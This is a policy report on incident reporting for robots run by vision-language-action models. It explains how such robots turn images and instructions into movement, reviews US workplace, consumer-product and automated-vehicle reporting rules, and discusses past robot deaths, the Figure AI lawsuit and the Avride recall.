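# Incident reporting for robots that run on foundation models: which events to report and what data to keep

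## How a robot driven by a foundation model works and what an incident report is for

A robot foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that controls a robot or plans for it across many tasks. An incident report describes an event in which a robot hurt a person, or nearly did, so that people who were not there can act on it. Factories have had robot accidents for decades, and the usual ways of reporting them developed around machines that repeat a programmed motion. A robot that uses camera images and a spoken request to work out each movement as it goes leaves different evidence, and much of it is lost within seconds unless someone has arranged to keep it.

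Until recently, engineers mostly built robot software as a pipeline, with separate modules to recognise objects, plan a path and drive the motors. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the newly founded Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), describes a shift from these pipelines to large general models that turn a plain request, such as "tidy the kitchen", into movements. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements.

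Robots of this sort are still few. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). Suppliers sold only about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use that year, many of them to research institutions or companies collecting training data (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Humanoids are a rough proxy, since VLAs also drive ordinary arms. Most humanoid applications remain specialised and often need a remote human operator (IFR, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). The numbers may soon grow. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026, and the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and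 Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). For homes, 1X planned to deliver its NEO humanoid to American buyers in late 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month, with remote operators doing part of the work at first (Mielnik, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, 2026).

In an invented example, someone tells a two-armed home robot to clear a table. The robot picks up a hot pan and swings it into a person's hand. It had received a model update the day before. Reporting duties often depend on whether a burn needs a doctor, so the example leaves that open for now.

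### From camera image to movement

The chain starts with sensors. Cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints supply positions, velocities and sometimes gripper forces. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, write the model's input at a given moment *t* as

*o*ₜ = [*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ, *ℓ*, *θ*]

where the *I* terms are the images from *n* cameras, *ℓ* is the instruction and *θ* is the state of the robot's own body. Nothing outside that list can affect the movement. The temperature of the pan is not on it, unless the images happen to give it away or the person mentions it.

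A fault can enter at this point. If somebody knocks a camera while dusting, the pan may appear a few centimetres from where it is. VLAs can be very sensitive to such changes. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark in which a changed viewpoint cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, from 76.5% to 1.1%, and sensor noise cut it to 19.3%.

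A robot can also act unsafely because its instruction omits physical details. "Clear the table" doesn't mention that the pan is hot or that a person is still sitting there. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of robot safety engineering, call this the semantic-physical gap, in which an abstract request omits the geometry and contact limits needed to carry it out safely. They want the model to ask for clarification in such cases or propose a more restricted action.

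Developers commonly build the VLA from a model that already handles images and text. They train it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks by remote control, so that it learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that follows, adapts the VLA to a particular robot or job, but it can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. For example, if yesterday's update included new recordings of people briskly clearing cold plates, the robot might now move a hot pan just as briskly. Kanwal and colleagues point out that this kind of adaptation can improve task performance but does not by itself guarantee safe movements.

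The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements generated together. The original version of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, output 50 steps at a time. At its target rate of 50 steps a second, a chunk covers one second of movement, though robots often execute only part of a chunk before switching to a new one. In π0 and many similar models, each chunk begins as random noise, which the model gradually refines into a movement, so the same image and instruction can produce different arm movements on different runs.

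Computing a chunk takes time, and the world does not wait. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measure the delay in control steps:

*d* = ⌊*δ* / Δ*t*⌋

Here *δ* is the time needed to produce a chunk, Δ*t* is the length of one control step, and the brackets mean rounding down. They report that a version of OpenVLA optimised for speed still needed 321 milliseconds on a data-centre processor. With 20-millisecond steps, *d* = 16. A hand reaching across the table at one metre per second travels about 32 centimetres in that time, so the arm would be moving based on an outdated picture of where the hand was. Newer systems can be quicker. The VLA in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) takes 80 milliseconds, or four steps, on a single consumer graphics card.

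If the model runs on a remote computer, the network adds delay. Black and colleagues quote 13 milliseconds for π0 over a wired connection in perfect conditions, and warn that a realistic delay could easily exceed 20 milliseconds. A poor home wifi connection could add far more.

The robot can either stand still while it waits for the next chunk or continue with the old one. Continuing is smoother, but the new chunk may follow a different plan. In an example from Black and colleagues, the old chunk goes over an obstacle, the new one goes under it, and switching directly between them makes the robot jerk violently. If the robot is holding a pan, that jerk could cause an accident by itself. Their method freezes the steps that the robot is bound to execute anyway and has the model fill in the rest to match. With this method, a robot lit a match despite delays above 300 milliseconds. In simulated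 tests, however, *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) found that this method and related ones still performed considerably worse when latency was high.

The low-level controller sits below the VLA and turns each step into motor commands. It is usually conventional software that compares where a joint is with where it should be and corrects the difference. Wear shows up at this level, where a joint with slack in its gears, changed friction or a faulty position sensor can carry the pan past the intended point even if every command from the model was sensible.

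The safety controller is a separate part, also usually conventional, that limits speed or force or stops the machine. Yang and colleagues argue that force and collision protection should run locally and that the task model should not be able to override it. In the pan example, such protection has two limits. First, stopping is not always safe. Yang and colleagues note that a robot holding a hot object may do better to set it down or back away. Second, a force limit does little to prevent burns, because hot metal can burn someone with a light touch, well below any sensible collision threshold.

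Finally, a person may have been controlling the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation and can cover part or all of a task. If a remote operator took over as the robot lifted the pan, the swing may have been the operator's mistake, or a correct command that arrived late. Handovers can also cause problems. Yang and colleagues warn that when nobody has made the transfer explicit, each side may expect the other to act.

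### Why the movement does not reveal its cause

A bystander's video would look much the same in all of these cases, with the arm swinging and the pan hitting the hand. But the displaced camera, the vague instruction, the new training recordings, the slow network and the worn joint each need a different fix, and only some of them are relevant to other people's robots.

Finding a fault also doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Sobolewski and colleagues point out that a defect in the image can be plainly visible and yet have little effect on a particular attempt, so it is more useful to estimate how much the risk of failure would fall without the defect. In one demonstration on a real robot arm, they introduced a distracting object, then blur, then fog, then near-darkness. Their method attributed little of the risk to the distracting object and a lot to the fog and darkness, and the robot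 finished the task once someone corrected the lighting. In the pan case, the timing of yesterday's update makes it an obvious suspect but doesn't prove that it was the cause. Investigators may have to run the model again on the recorded inputs, or in a simulator, to find out.

A pre-programmed industrial arm follows a list of positions, speeds and conditions, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper and waiting for a signal from the conveyor. After an accident, an engineer can open the program, find the instruction that was active and see where it sent the arm. The cause may still be something else, such as a broken sensor or a gate that someone propped open, but the engineer knows what the arm was supposed to do. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation that follows predefined sequences in structured settings from robots that make decisions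 according to context. It adds that models that go directly from sensor input to action are harder to interpret and so need more testing after development.

A VLA's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters acting on one particular set of images, so there is no line of code that reads "swing left". Researchers, including PAISI's founders, have begun to identify meaningful patterns inside these models, but according to the white paper, how those patterns combine with the robot's movements remains poorly understood. For now, an investigator who has the model but not the inputs from that second can learn very little about why the robot moved as it did.

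### The terms

In this report, an *incident* is an event in which a robot's behaviour caused or contributed to harm. The definition includes "contributed to" because a person can be burned both because they reached across the robot's path and because the robot moved too fast. A *near miss* is an event that caused no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. The burn would have been a near miss if the person's hand had been ten centimetres further back and the robot had not touched it.

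Neither is the same as a failed task. Published success rates for robot foundation models are typically 80 to 90% in controlled tests, according to PAISI, so requiring a report for every failure, such as a dropped spoon, would produce too many reports to handle. A robot can also complete its task and still do something dangerous, which Yang and colleagues call unsafe success. The pan example fits this description if the robot goes on to put the pan in the sink. A company that logs only whether the table ended up clear would record a success despite the burn.

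A *trigger* is a condition that requires someone to file a report, such as a death, a hospital admission or a malfunction. Triggers vary widely between legal systems and industries, and many incidents meet none of them.

The evidence consists of provenance data and runtime data. *Provenance data* record how the robot was built and configured at the time: model version, training and fine-tuning history, prompts, software, hardware and calibration. *Runtime data* record what it sensed, was told, computed and did around the event, and an event recorder can store them in protected form. In the pan example, the contents of yesterday's update are provenance data, and the camera images from the second before contact are runtime data. A company that keeps track of its versions can often reconstruct provenance data weeks later, but runtime data usually can't be recreated if they weren't saved.

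*Exposure data* are the hours the robots operated, the tasks they performed or the miles they traveled. They cover the whole fleet rather than any one event, and they are needed to convert a count of incidents into a rate.

### What a report is for

People want incident reports for at least four reasons, and the reasons pull against each other.

One purpose of an incident report is early warning. Thousands of robots may run the same model, so a faulty update could reach all of them within a day. A useful warning needs to be fast, but it can be limited to what happened, which robot and model version were involved, and how many other robots have the same combination. It may turn out to be wrong. Near misses are especially valuable, and Yang and colleagues would also log unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and human corrections, since these can expose a weakness before anyone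 gets hurt.

Learning the cause, by contrast, requires detailed evidence from a small number of events, with images, commands and joint readings timestamped by a common clock, and it can take months. It also requires candour, because an engineer who suspects that the new training recordings were a mistake has to be willing to write that down.

Holding people accountable makes it harder for them to be candid, because what they write in a report may be used in a lawsuit. To decide who should pay or change their conduct, a court or regulator needs to know who approved the update, what tests they had seen, who had control of the arm when it made contact, and whether anybody altered the record afterwards. Much of this has little to do with how the arm physically moved. Yang and colleagues caution against blaming only the component that produced the final visible error, because supervision, integration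 and organisational decisions may also have contributed.

Statistics, the last of the four, need very little detail about each event, but events must be recorded consistently. If one fleet has four burns in 200,000 operating hours and another has one in 10,000, the first has more burns but a lower rate, at 2 per 100,000 hours compared with 10. If a third fleet has run for 10,000 hours without a burn, its true rate could still be as high as about 30 per 100,000 hours at the usual 95% confidence level, three times the second fleet's observed rate. Yang and colleagues note that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance.

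A single form is unlikely to serve all four purposes well, because no one can reasonably be expected to compile a full technical file within a day, and a one-page notice is too short to explain why a robot's arm swung.

### Who knows what

Several parties usually share responsibility for a robot of this kind. The model developer trains the VLA and knows what went into an update and how the new version performed in tests. It may never have seen the kitchen, but if the model runs on its servers, it may hold the relevant images and movement data. The robot maker builds the body and knows the joints, the sensors, their calibration and the safety controller. If it licenses the model from someone else, it may be unable to inspect the model's internals, since Kanwal and colleagues note that these are not always easy to access.

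Some robots reach the customer through an integrator, a firm that combines the robot, model, cameras and tools for a particular site and chooses settings such as speed limits and standing prompts. Warehouses and factories commonly have one. A home robot typically arrives ready-made, so the maker fills that role. The operator runs the robot from day to day and may also employ the people who steer it remotely. Operators know the hours worked, the handovers, and the minor events of the previous week that nobody thought worth reporting. The user gives the instruction or stands nearby. In the pan case, the user knows what was said, where the hand was and how bad the burn is, but almost certainly could not name the model version.

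One company can fill several of these roles. PAISI lists 1X and Figure AI as developing both a humanoid and the model that runs it, and Physical Intelligence as a model company. A firm that develops both may hold the evidence in one place, which speeds up an investigation but also leaves the firm in control of nearly everything an outsider would want to check. If the robot and the model come from separate firms, each can truthfully say that its own part worked to specification.

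The law does not yet settle who is responsible when highly autonomous machines cause harm. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodied AI* that this will take new liability rules, and Li and colleagues found regulators and corporate buyers asking how companies control updates and who is responsible for the result. A more immediate problem for reporting is that the person with the burned hand learns of the harm first but knows least about its cause. The developer could compare yesterday's model with today's, but may never hear about the burn unless somebody has a duty to report it.

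## Robot injuries in US workplaces and homes

Two general reporting duties already cover most robots in the United States. Employers must tell the federal workplace regulator when a worker dies or suffers certain serious injuries, and companies that make or sell consumer products must tell a different agency about dangerous ones. Neither duty depends on how the machine works, so robots running a VLA come under the same rules as other workplace machines and consumer products. However, the agencies learn little about what the robot was doing and why.

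### What employers must report

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the workplace system. Under its rule as of July 2026 (eCFR, *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*), an employer has eight hours to report an employee's death from a work-related incident and 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or an in-patient hospitalization. If the employer learns of the event late, the same limits apply from that point.

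The rules exclude many injuries. Hospitalization means formal admission for care or treatment, so a night under observation does not count. A lost fingertip counts as an amputation even if the bone is intact, but a broken tooth does not. Employers need to report a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident, and the other injuries only if they occur within 24 hours. Most crashes on public roads are exempt, though automated cars have their own crash-reporting system.

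Suppose the robot with the hot pan works in a restaurant and burns a cook. If a hospital admits the cook for treatment that evening, the restaurant has 24 hours to report the injury to OSHA. If the emergency department dresses the burn and sends the cook home, the restaurant doesn't have to report it, although the burn may belong in the injury records that many employers have to keep. The rule covers only employees, so it wouldn't apply to a burned customer. It also doesn't require the robot's maker or the model's developer to report anything, and the restaurant doesn't have to tell them what happened.

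The employer must supply eight items: the establishment's name, the place and time of the incident, the type of event, the number of employees affected, their names, a contact person and a brief description. None of these items concerns the machine, so an employer could truthfully write "cook burned by hot pan" without mentioning that a robot was involved.

### Three accidents in OSHA's records

OSHA also publishes short summaries of accidents it has investigated. *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a death at Superior Industries International, where the agency opened an inspection in August 1994. A worker was inside a machining unit, adjusting it for a different wheel size, with the robot's controls in his hands. He apparently activated the robot while bending over to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it.

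The Machine Record, a private register of robot incidents, has two later summaries. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes an accident in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a robotic cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment. The employee watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull. *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* describes a June 2021 accident with automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which move goods without a driver. An employee was working on one AGV when a second drove up and broke his leg with its forks.

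| | 1994 death | 2018 death | 2021 broken leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Adjusting a machine for a new wheel size | Checking a sensor adjustment | Working on another AGV |
| Sequence | Worker apparently activated the robot, which pinned him | Two normal cycles, then worker entered during the third | Second AGV approached and hit him |
| Body part | Not given | Head | Leg |
| Robot make and model | Not given | Not given | Not given |
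| Control mode | Worker held the controls; mode not given | Operator restarted the cell; mode not given | Not given |
| Sensor state | Not given | Worker had adjusted a sensor; no readings | Not given |
| Software version | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The missing rows may not matter much for the 2018 death. Based on the summary, the robot did the same thing in its third cycle as in the first two, and the lesson is to keep people out of a running cell. If a VLA had been controlling the arm, the employee could have predicted less about the third cycle from two good ones, because the arm's movements can vary from run to run.

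The 2021 case is harder to learn from because readers can't tell from the two-sentence summary whether the second AGV failed to detect the man, detected him but failed to stop, or had no sensor facing him.

In two other deaths, a machine restarted after a worker went to fix a sensor problem. Claims Journal (2019) describes a worker at a water bottling plant who reached under the forks of a driverless forklift in December 2015 to remove a strip of plastic that was interfering with its sensors. He hadn't cut the power, and once the plastic was gone, the forklift reactivated and brought its forks down on him. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) describes a 20-year-old worker who entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault after the assembly line stopped. The robot restarted abruptly and killed her. OSHA announced 23 violations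 and faulted the plant for having no procedures to prevent machinery from starting during maintenance. That finding doesn't depend on what the sensor was doing, but an investigator would need the sensor's history to learn why the robot moved at that moment.

Some investigations collect more detail. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a research agency, investigated a death at a die-casting plant in 1984. Its *Fatal Accident Summary Report* (1984) identifies the robot as a Unimate and describes a safety rail with an interlocked gate but also openings. Coworkers said they had seen the victim enter the robot's area before. An investigator can establish these details by visiting the site and talking to people, but could not recover a VLA's unsaved camera images that way.

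### Counting deaths by keyword

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, NIOSH researcher Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths over those 26 years. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, news reports, government files and other documents. Its codes for the source of an injury did not separate robots from other machinery, so he searched the written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches to confirm that a robot had been involved. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 cases.

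Most of the cases resembled those in OSHA's summaries. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths, and in 32, according to the description, the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specified the task for 17 of them, 12 of whom were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

Layne thinks the count of 41 deaths is probably too low. His search left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot", and some descriptions had too little detail. Only 53% of the cases from 1992–2004 included the type of robot, compared with 91% from 2005–2017. The census also removes brand names and other proprietary information from its descriptions, so no keyword search could identify the deaths that involved one company's robot or a particular version of its model.

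Each period of five or six years had seven to nine deaths, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. Robots may have become much safer, but these figures are weak evidence of that. Worldwide installations are a poor measure of American workers' exposure to robots, and some early deaths may have been missed because the descriptions from those years were less detailed.

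A listing in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* shows 20 matches for the keyword "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024. Eleven are non-fatal, including a worker who lost a finger while removing a tire from a rim. The other nine are marked as fatalities, but one of them is titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". That leaves at most eight robot deaths in the listing over about five years, close to the earlier pace. The comparison is loose, because OSHA and the census gather cases differently and the keyword may miss some.

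Newer census figures will not be fully comparable with Layne's either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, a revised injury classification took effect with the 2023 data and broke the statistical series.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, used public OSHA and NIOSH records of 42 accidents to design test cases for software that works out who was responsible for an accident. They took patterns from the records and used a simulator to generate more than 1,000 incidents with known causes. The collection is not an update of Layne's 41 cases, and it cannot be used to estimate how often robots hurt people. Tests on the simulated incidents also cannot show how well the software would perform on a real accident with patchy evidence.

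The collection does agree with Layne on one point. Its most common fatal pattern is an unexpected start-up, typically during maintenance. In Du and Chen's simulation of this pattern, a robot hits a worker because nobody issued a stop command before the worker went in, even though every command the machines received complied with the rules. An investigator with a complete command log would find nothing wrong unless they knew which command was missing.

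### What sellers of home robots must report

OSHA's rule rarely applies in private homes. There, the main duty to report comes from the Consumer Product Safety Act, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers all have this duty, but a company is excused if it knows that another has already adequately informed the agency. A developer that only licenses a model to the robot's maker doesn't clearly belong to any of these four groups. An injured person has no duty to report but can file a complaint on the agency's website.

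Under CPSC guidance, a company has 24 hours to report after obtaining reportable information. If the company is unsure whether the information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the Commission presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have uncovered.

Companies must report a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if nobody has been hurt. They may therefore have to report a near miss, which OSHA's rule never requires. The Commission's interpretation of the duty, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), also covers products built exactly as designed. One of its examples is a garage exhaust fan that should switch on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level, but doesn't. The Commission considers the fan defective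 because people rely on it, even though nobody knows why it fails. By the same reasoning, a robot maker could not delay its report until engineers understood why the VLA swung the pan.

The Commission does not call a sharp knife defective, even though it can injure someone badly, because a knife has to be sharp to be useful. A robot maker might similarly argue that any machine that handles hot pans carries some risk. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed for a robot that moves safely on most attempts and dangerously on a few.

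The Commission presumes that an injury is serious if it keeps someone away from work or school for more than a day. A burn that led to two days off work would qualify, even without the hospital admission that OSHA's rule requires. The company whose product is under suspicion first judges whether the evidence reasonably points to a defect or an unreasonable risk, so one serious burn doesn't automatically require it to report.

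The full report is much more detailed than OSHA's eight items. CPSC's *Required Report Information* (2013) lists model numbers, manufacturing date codes, technical drawings, test results, complaints and the number of units in consumers' hands. It does not mention software. A date code shows when the factory made a robot, but two robots with the same code could run different versions of a VLA, and one robot could run several versions in a year. The company must also summarise design changes to each model "during its production". A careful company might include VLA updates in this summary, but the wording does not clearly cover updates installed after the sale.

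Most of this information stays confidential. The CPSC generally cannot disclose a company's report unless it files a legal complaint, reaches a settlement, publishes a safety finding or gets the manufacturer's consent. Companies can report while denying that a defect exists, and confidentiality may make them more willing to do so. But it also limits early warning. If a robot maker reports a dangerous movement, the CPSC generally can't tell other companies that use the same foundation model.

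President Trump removed three commissioners of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in May 2025, and a district judge briefly reinstated them. An appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members*, 2026), and the judge closed the case on November 30 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). Two new commissioners joined under Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, restoring the quorum on September 8 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026).

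Feldman described the CPSC's recent enforcement results as unprecedented. Former staff fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. The agency still enforces the reporting duty. In 2026 it announced a civil penalty against a treadmill seller, Johnson Health Tech Trading, for failing to immediately report a fall hazard.

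Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, notes that the CPSC has not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. He wants companies to report near misses, unexpected autonomous behaviour, privacy violations and cyberattacks as well as injuries, and argues that current law does not make clear which agency should receive these reports. The CPSC is clearly the right agency for a dangerous defect in a home robot, so his criticism applies better to strange behaviour that nobody has yet linked to a defect.

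### Humanoids and the Figure AI lawsuit

None of the 41 deaths Layne counted could have involved a VLA, because his data end years before developers built the first ones. He judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. No title in OSHA's listing, which runs to February 2024, mentions a humanoid. This is weak evidence that such injuries haven't happened, since the listing stops before humanoids became at all common and employers do not have to state what kind of software controlled a robot.

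The best-known safety complaint about a humanoid robot became public through an employment lawsuit. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure had fired him for raising safety concerns. He said he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

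Those are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the gash they describe is property damage, not an injury. It is also unclear what was controlling the robot then. Figure has a VLA called Helix, but the robot could have been running other software, or a person could have been operating it.

Even if the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel described it, OSHA's rule would not have required a report, because nobody died, lost a body part or was hospitalized. The consumer-product duty applies to products distributed in commerce, so it probably would not cover a prototype in a company's own building either. Yet Figure was preparing robots for homes, and according to Ingold it placed its next model, Figure 03, in some homes for testing in late 2025.

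## Automated cars in the US and the Cruise crash

Of the federal reporting rules in the United States, those for automated cars come closest to what robots that run on foundation models would need, because they cover machines that plan their own movements among people, often with learned models. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued the rules as a standing order that requires named companies to report certain crashes. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise omitted the dragging from its first reports under the order.

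### Who must report, and when

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to the companies on its service list, which include carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye. Because the order treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, a company that develops only the software has its own duty to report. Consumer product law does not clearly impose such a duty. The order also covers prototypes on publicly accessible roads. It does not cover a humanoid in a warehouse, because a humanoid is not a motor vehicle.

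The order deals with two kinds of system. An automated driving system performs the whole task of driving, at least under some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system controls steering and speed together, but a person must watch the road the whole time. ("Level 2" comes from a scale by the engineering society SAE, on which automated driving systems occupy Levels 3 to 5.)

A company has to report a crash only if the system was engaged between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on counts, even if the system did not engage. Without this window, companies would not have to report crashes in which the software handed back control or the driver took over just before impact. A similar rule for robots would cover a case in which a remote operator took over two seconds before a hot pan the robot was holding hit someone's hand.

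The deadline depends on the result of the crash and the kind of system.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Anyone taken to a hospital for treatment | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
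| Air bag deployment | Five calendar days | Five calendar days |
| Vehicle tow-away | Five calendar days | No report |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

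Serious results count whichever vehicle they happen in, so an air bag deploying in the other car is enough. The hospital trigger is also easier to meet than OSHA's, because it covers a trip to the emergency department for treatment. A car that touched nothing may still count as involved in a crash if someone alleges that its steering or braking contributed to another vehicle's collision. But there must be a collision, so the company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that runs a red light if everyone swerves in time.

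The reporting period starts when the company has notice of the crash, which can come from any source, including a lawsuit, a customer or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What goes on the form

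The form covers basic facts about the vehicle, the road and the crash: make and model, surface conditions, what the car hit, the worst injury alleged, and whether the automation was engaged. It also records whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed the system. One field lists the kinds of crash data available. A free-text narrative describes what happened before, during and after the impact.

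The form has a field for the version of the automation feature, which neither OSHA's eight items nor the consumer product rules include. The version is useful provenance data but perhaps coarse, because the order describes it as a trade name or other designator, and a trade name can stay the same through many software updates. The form does not include sensor recordings or the software's history, though the agency can demand both if it decides to investigate.

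NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the car was within its design domain, and the narrative. They must send a supporting request for any of these fields and, in the narrative, bracket the specific passages they want withheld. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that the information stays confidential while the chief counsel considers a properly filed request. Engineers at other companies would most want to read these three fields, because without them the public file may show that a car hit a cyclist but not which software was driving or how the collision happened.

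### What changed in 2025

The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and required an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why the agency extended the first deadline to five days. The one-day deadline meant companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash.

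The amendment also removed the fixed ten-day update. A company now updates a five-day report only if it learns something materially new about certain fields, including the narrative, and the update is due by the 15th of the following month. Companies with nothing to report no longer have to file a monthly report. Tow-aways no longer trigger a report for Level 2 systems, and companies no longer have to report the lowest-damage crashes in which another vehicle struck an automated car.

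Usually, only one company now has to report each crash, even if a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator all know about it. Duplicate reports had done little to help investigators and sometimes caused confusion. A second company must still report if it has materially different information, but it can't judge this without knowing what the first company wrote. This problem could matter more for robots, because the robot maker and the model developer often hold different evidence.

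The 30-second window, the broad definitions of "crash" and "notice", and the three confidential fields all survived the amendment.

### The 2026 renewal and the planned permanent rule

Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information from the public. NHTSA began seeking a renewal on March 4, 2026, and received 14 comments. Most were supportive but included requests for changes, all of which NHTSA declined. It replied to the comments in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published on May 26, and asked for approval for another three years.

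Even with that approval, the order's reporting duty would end in April 2028, three years after the order was issued. NHTSA plans to write the duty into ordinary regulations, and the law firm Sidley notes that the proposed rule may also expand what companies have to report. The proposal was still on the Department of Transportation's agenda after NHTSA withdrew a separate, voluntary programme for automated cars in June 2026.

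NHTSA also wants to define the driving skills an automated car must have and the tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). An entry on the federal agenda from the Office of Management and Budget says the agency will look for metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. A House committee has approved a transport bill that includes incident reporting for automated commercial vehicles (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

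The order has had at least one clear success. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or failing to respond to vehicles and objects ahead. According to Inside Global Tech, the agency acted after reviewing video of several incidents and the reports Avride had filed under the order. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury that did not require hospitalization. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles running software older than version RC-01-05. These vehicles could change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance.

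A reporting rule that covered only deaths and hospital visits might not have revealed this pattern, because it appeared mostly in crashes that hurt nobody. The recall also shows why the software version needs to be recorded precisely. Avride could identify the affected cars by version number and planned to update all of them by the end of the month. A robot maker with a faulty VLA update would want to find and update its robots in the same way.

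### The dispute over cost and missing crashes

In its supporting statements, NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year. At two hours per report, the work would take 19,208 hours (including two for setting up new accounts) and cost about $2.4 million in labour, an average of roughly $22,000 per company. The previous estimate was 31,319 hours.

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), considers this figure far too low because it covers only the crashes that companies report. To find those, a carmaker has to check every crash it hears about, and early accounts often leave out whether the driver had switched on the assistance system. The group says that from 2018 to 2022, carmakers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate early-warning rule. The work will grow as the technology spreads. By model year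 2025, steering assistance combined with adaptive cruise control was available in roughly half of new vehicles.

This objection to the estimate is fair, but the order would still not be expensive. If carmakers spent two hours on each of those 18,000 cases, they would need another 36,000 hours, or about $4.5 million at NHTSA's average hourly labour cost. That is less than 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in the country. The real number of cases may be higher, since the order defines notice more broadly than the early-warning rule, but it would have to be far higher to make the order expensive.

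The Alliance's biggest request is to end reporting for Level 2 systems, which would remove about 4,000 of the expected reports, or 42%. It argues that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA has other sources, such as consumer complaints and early-warning reports. Those sources are poor substitutes. Early-warning reports arrive quarterly, depend on someone alleging a defect, and do not identify which vehicles have driver assistance, according to NHTSA's supporting statements. NHTSA also says that Level 2 reports have informed many investigations.

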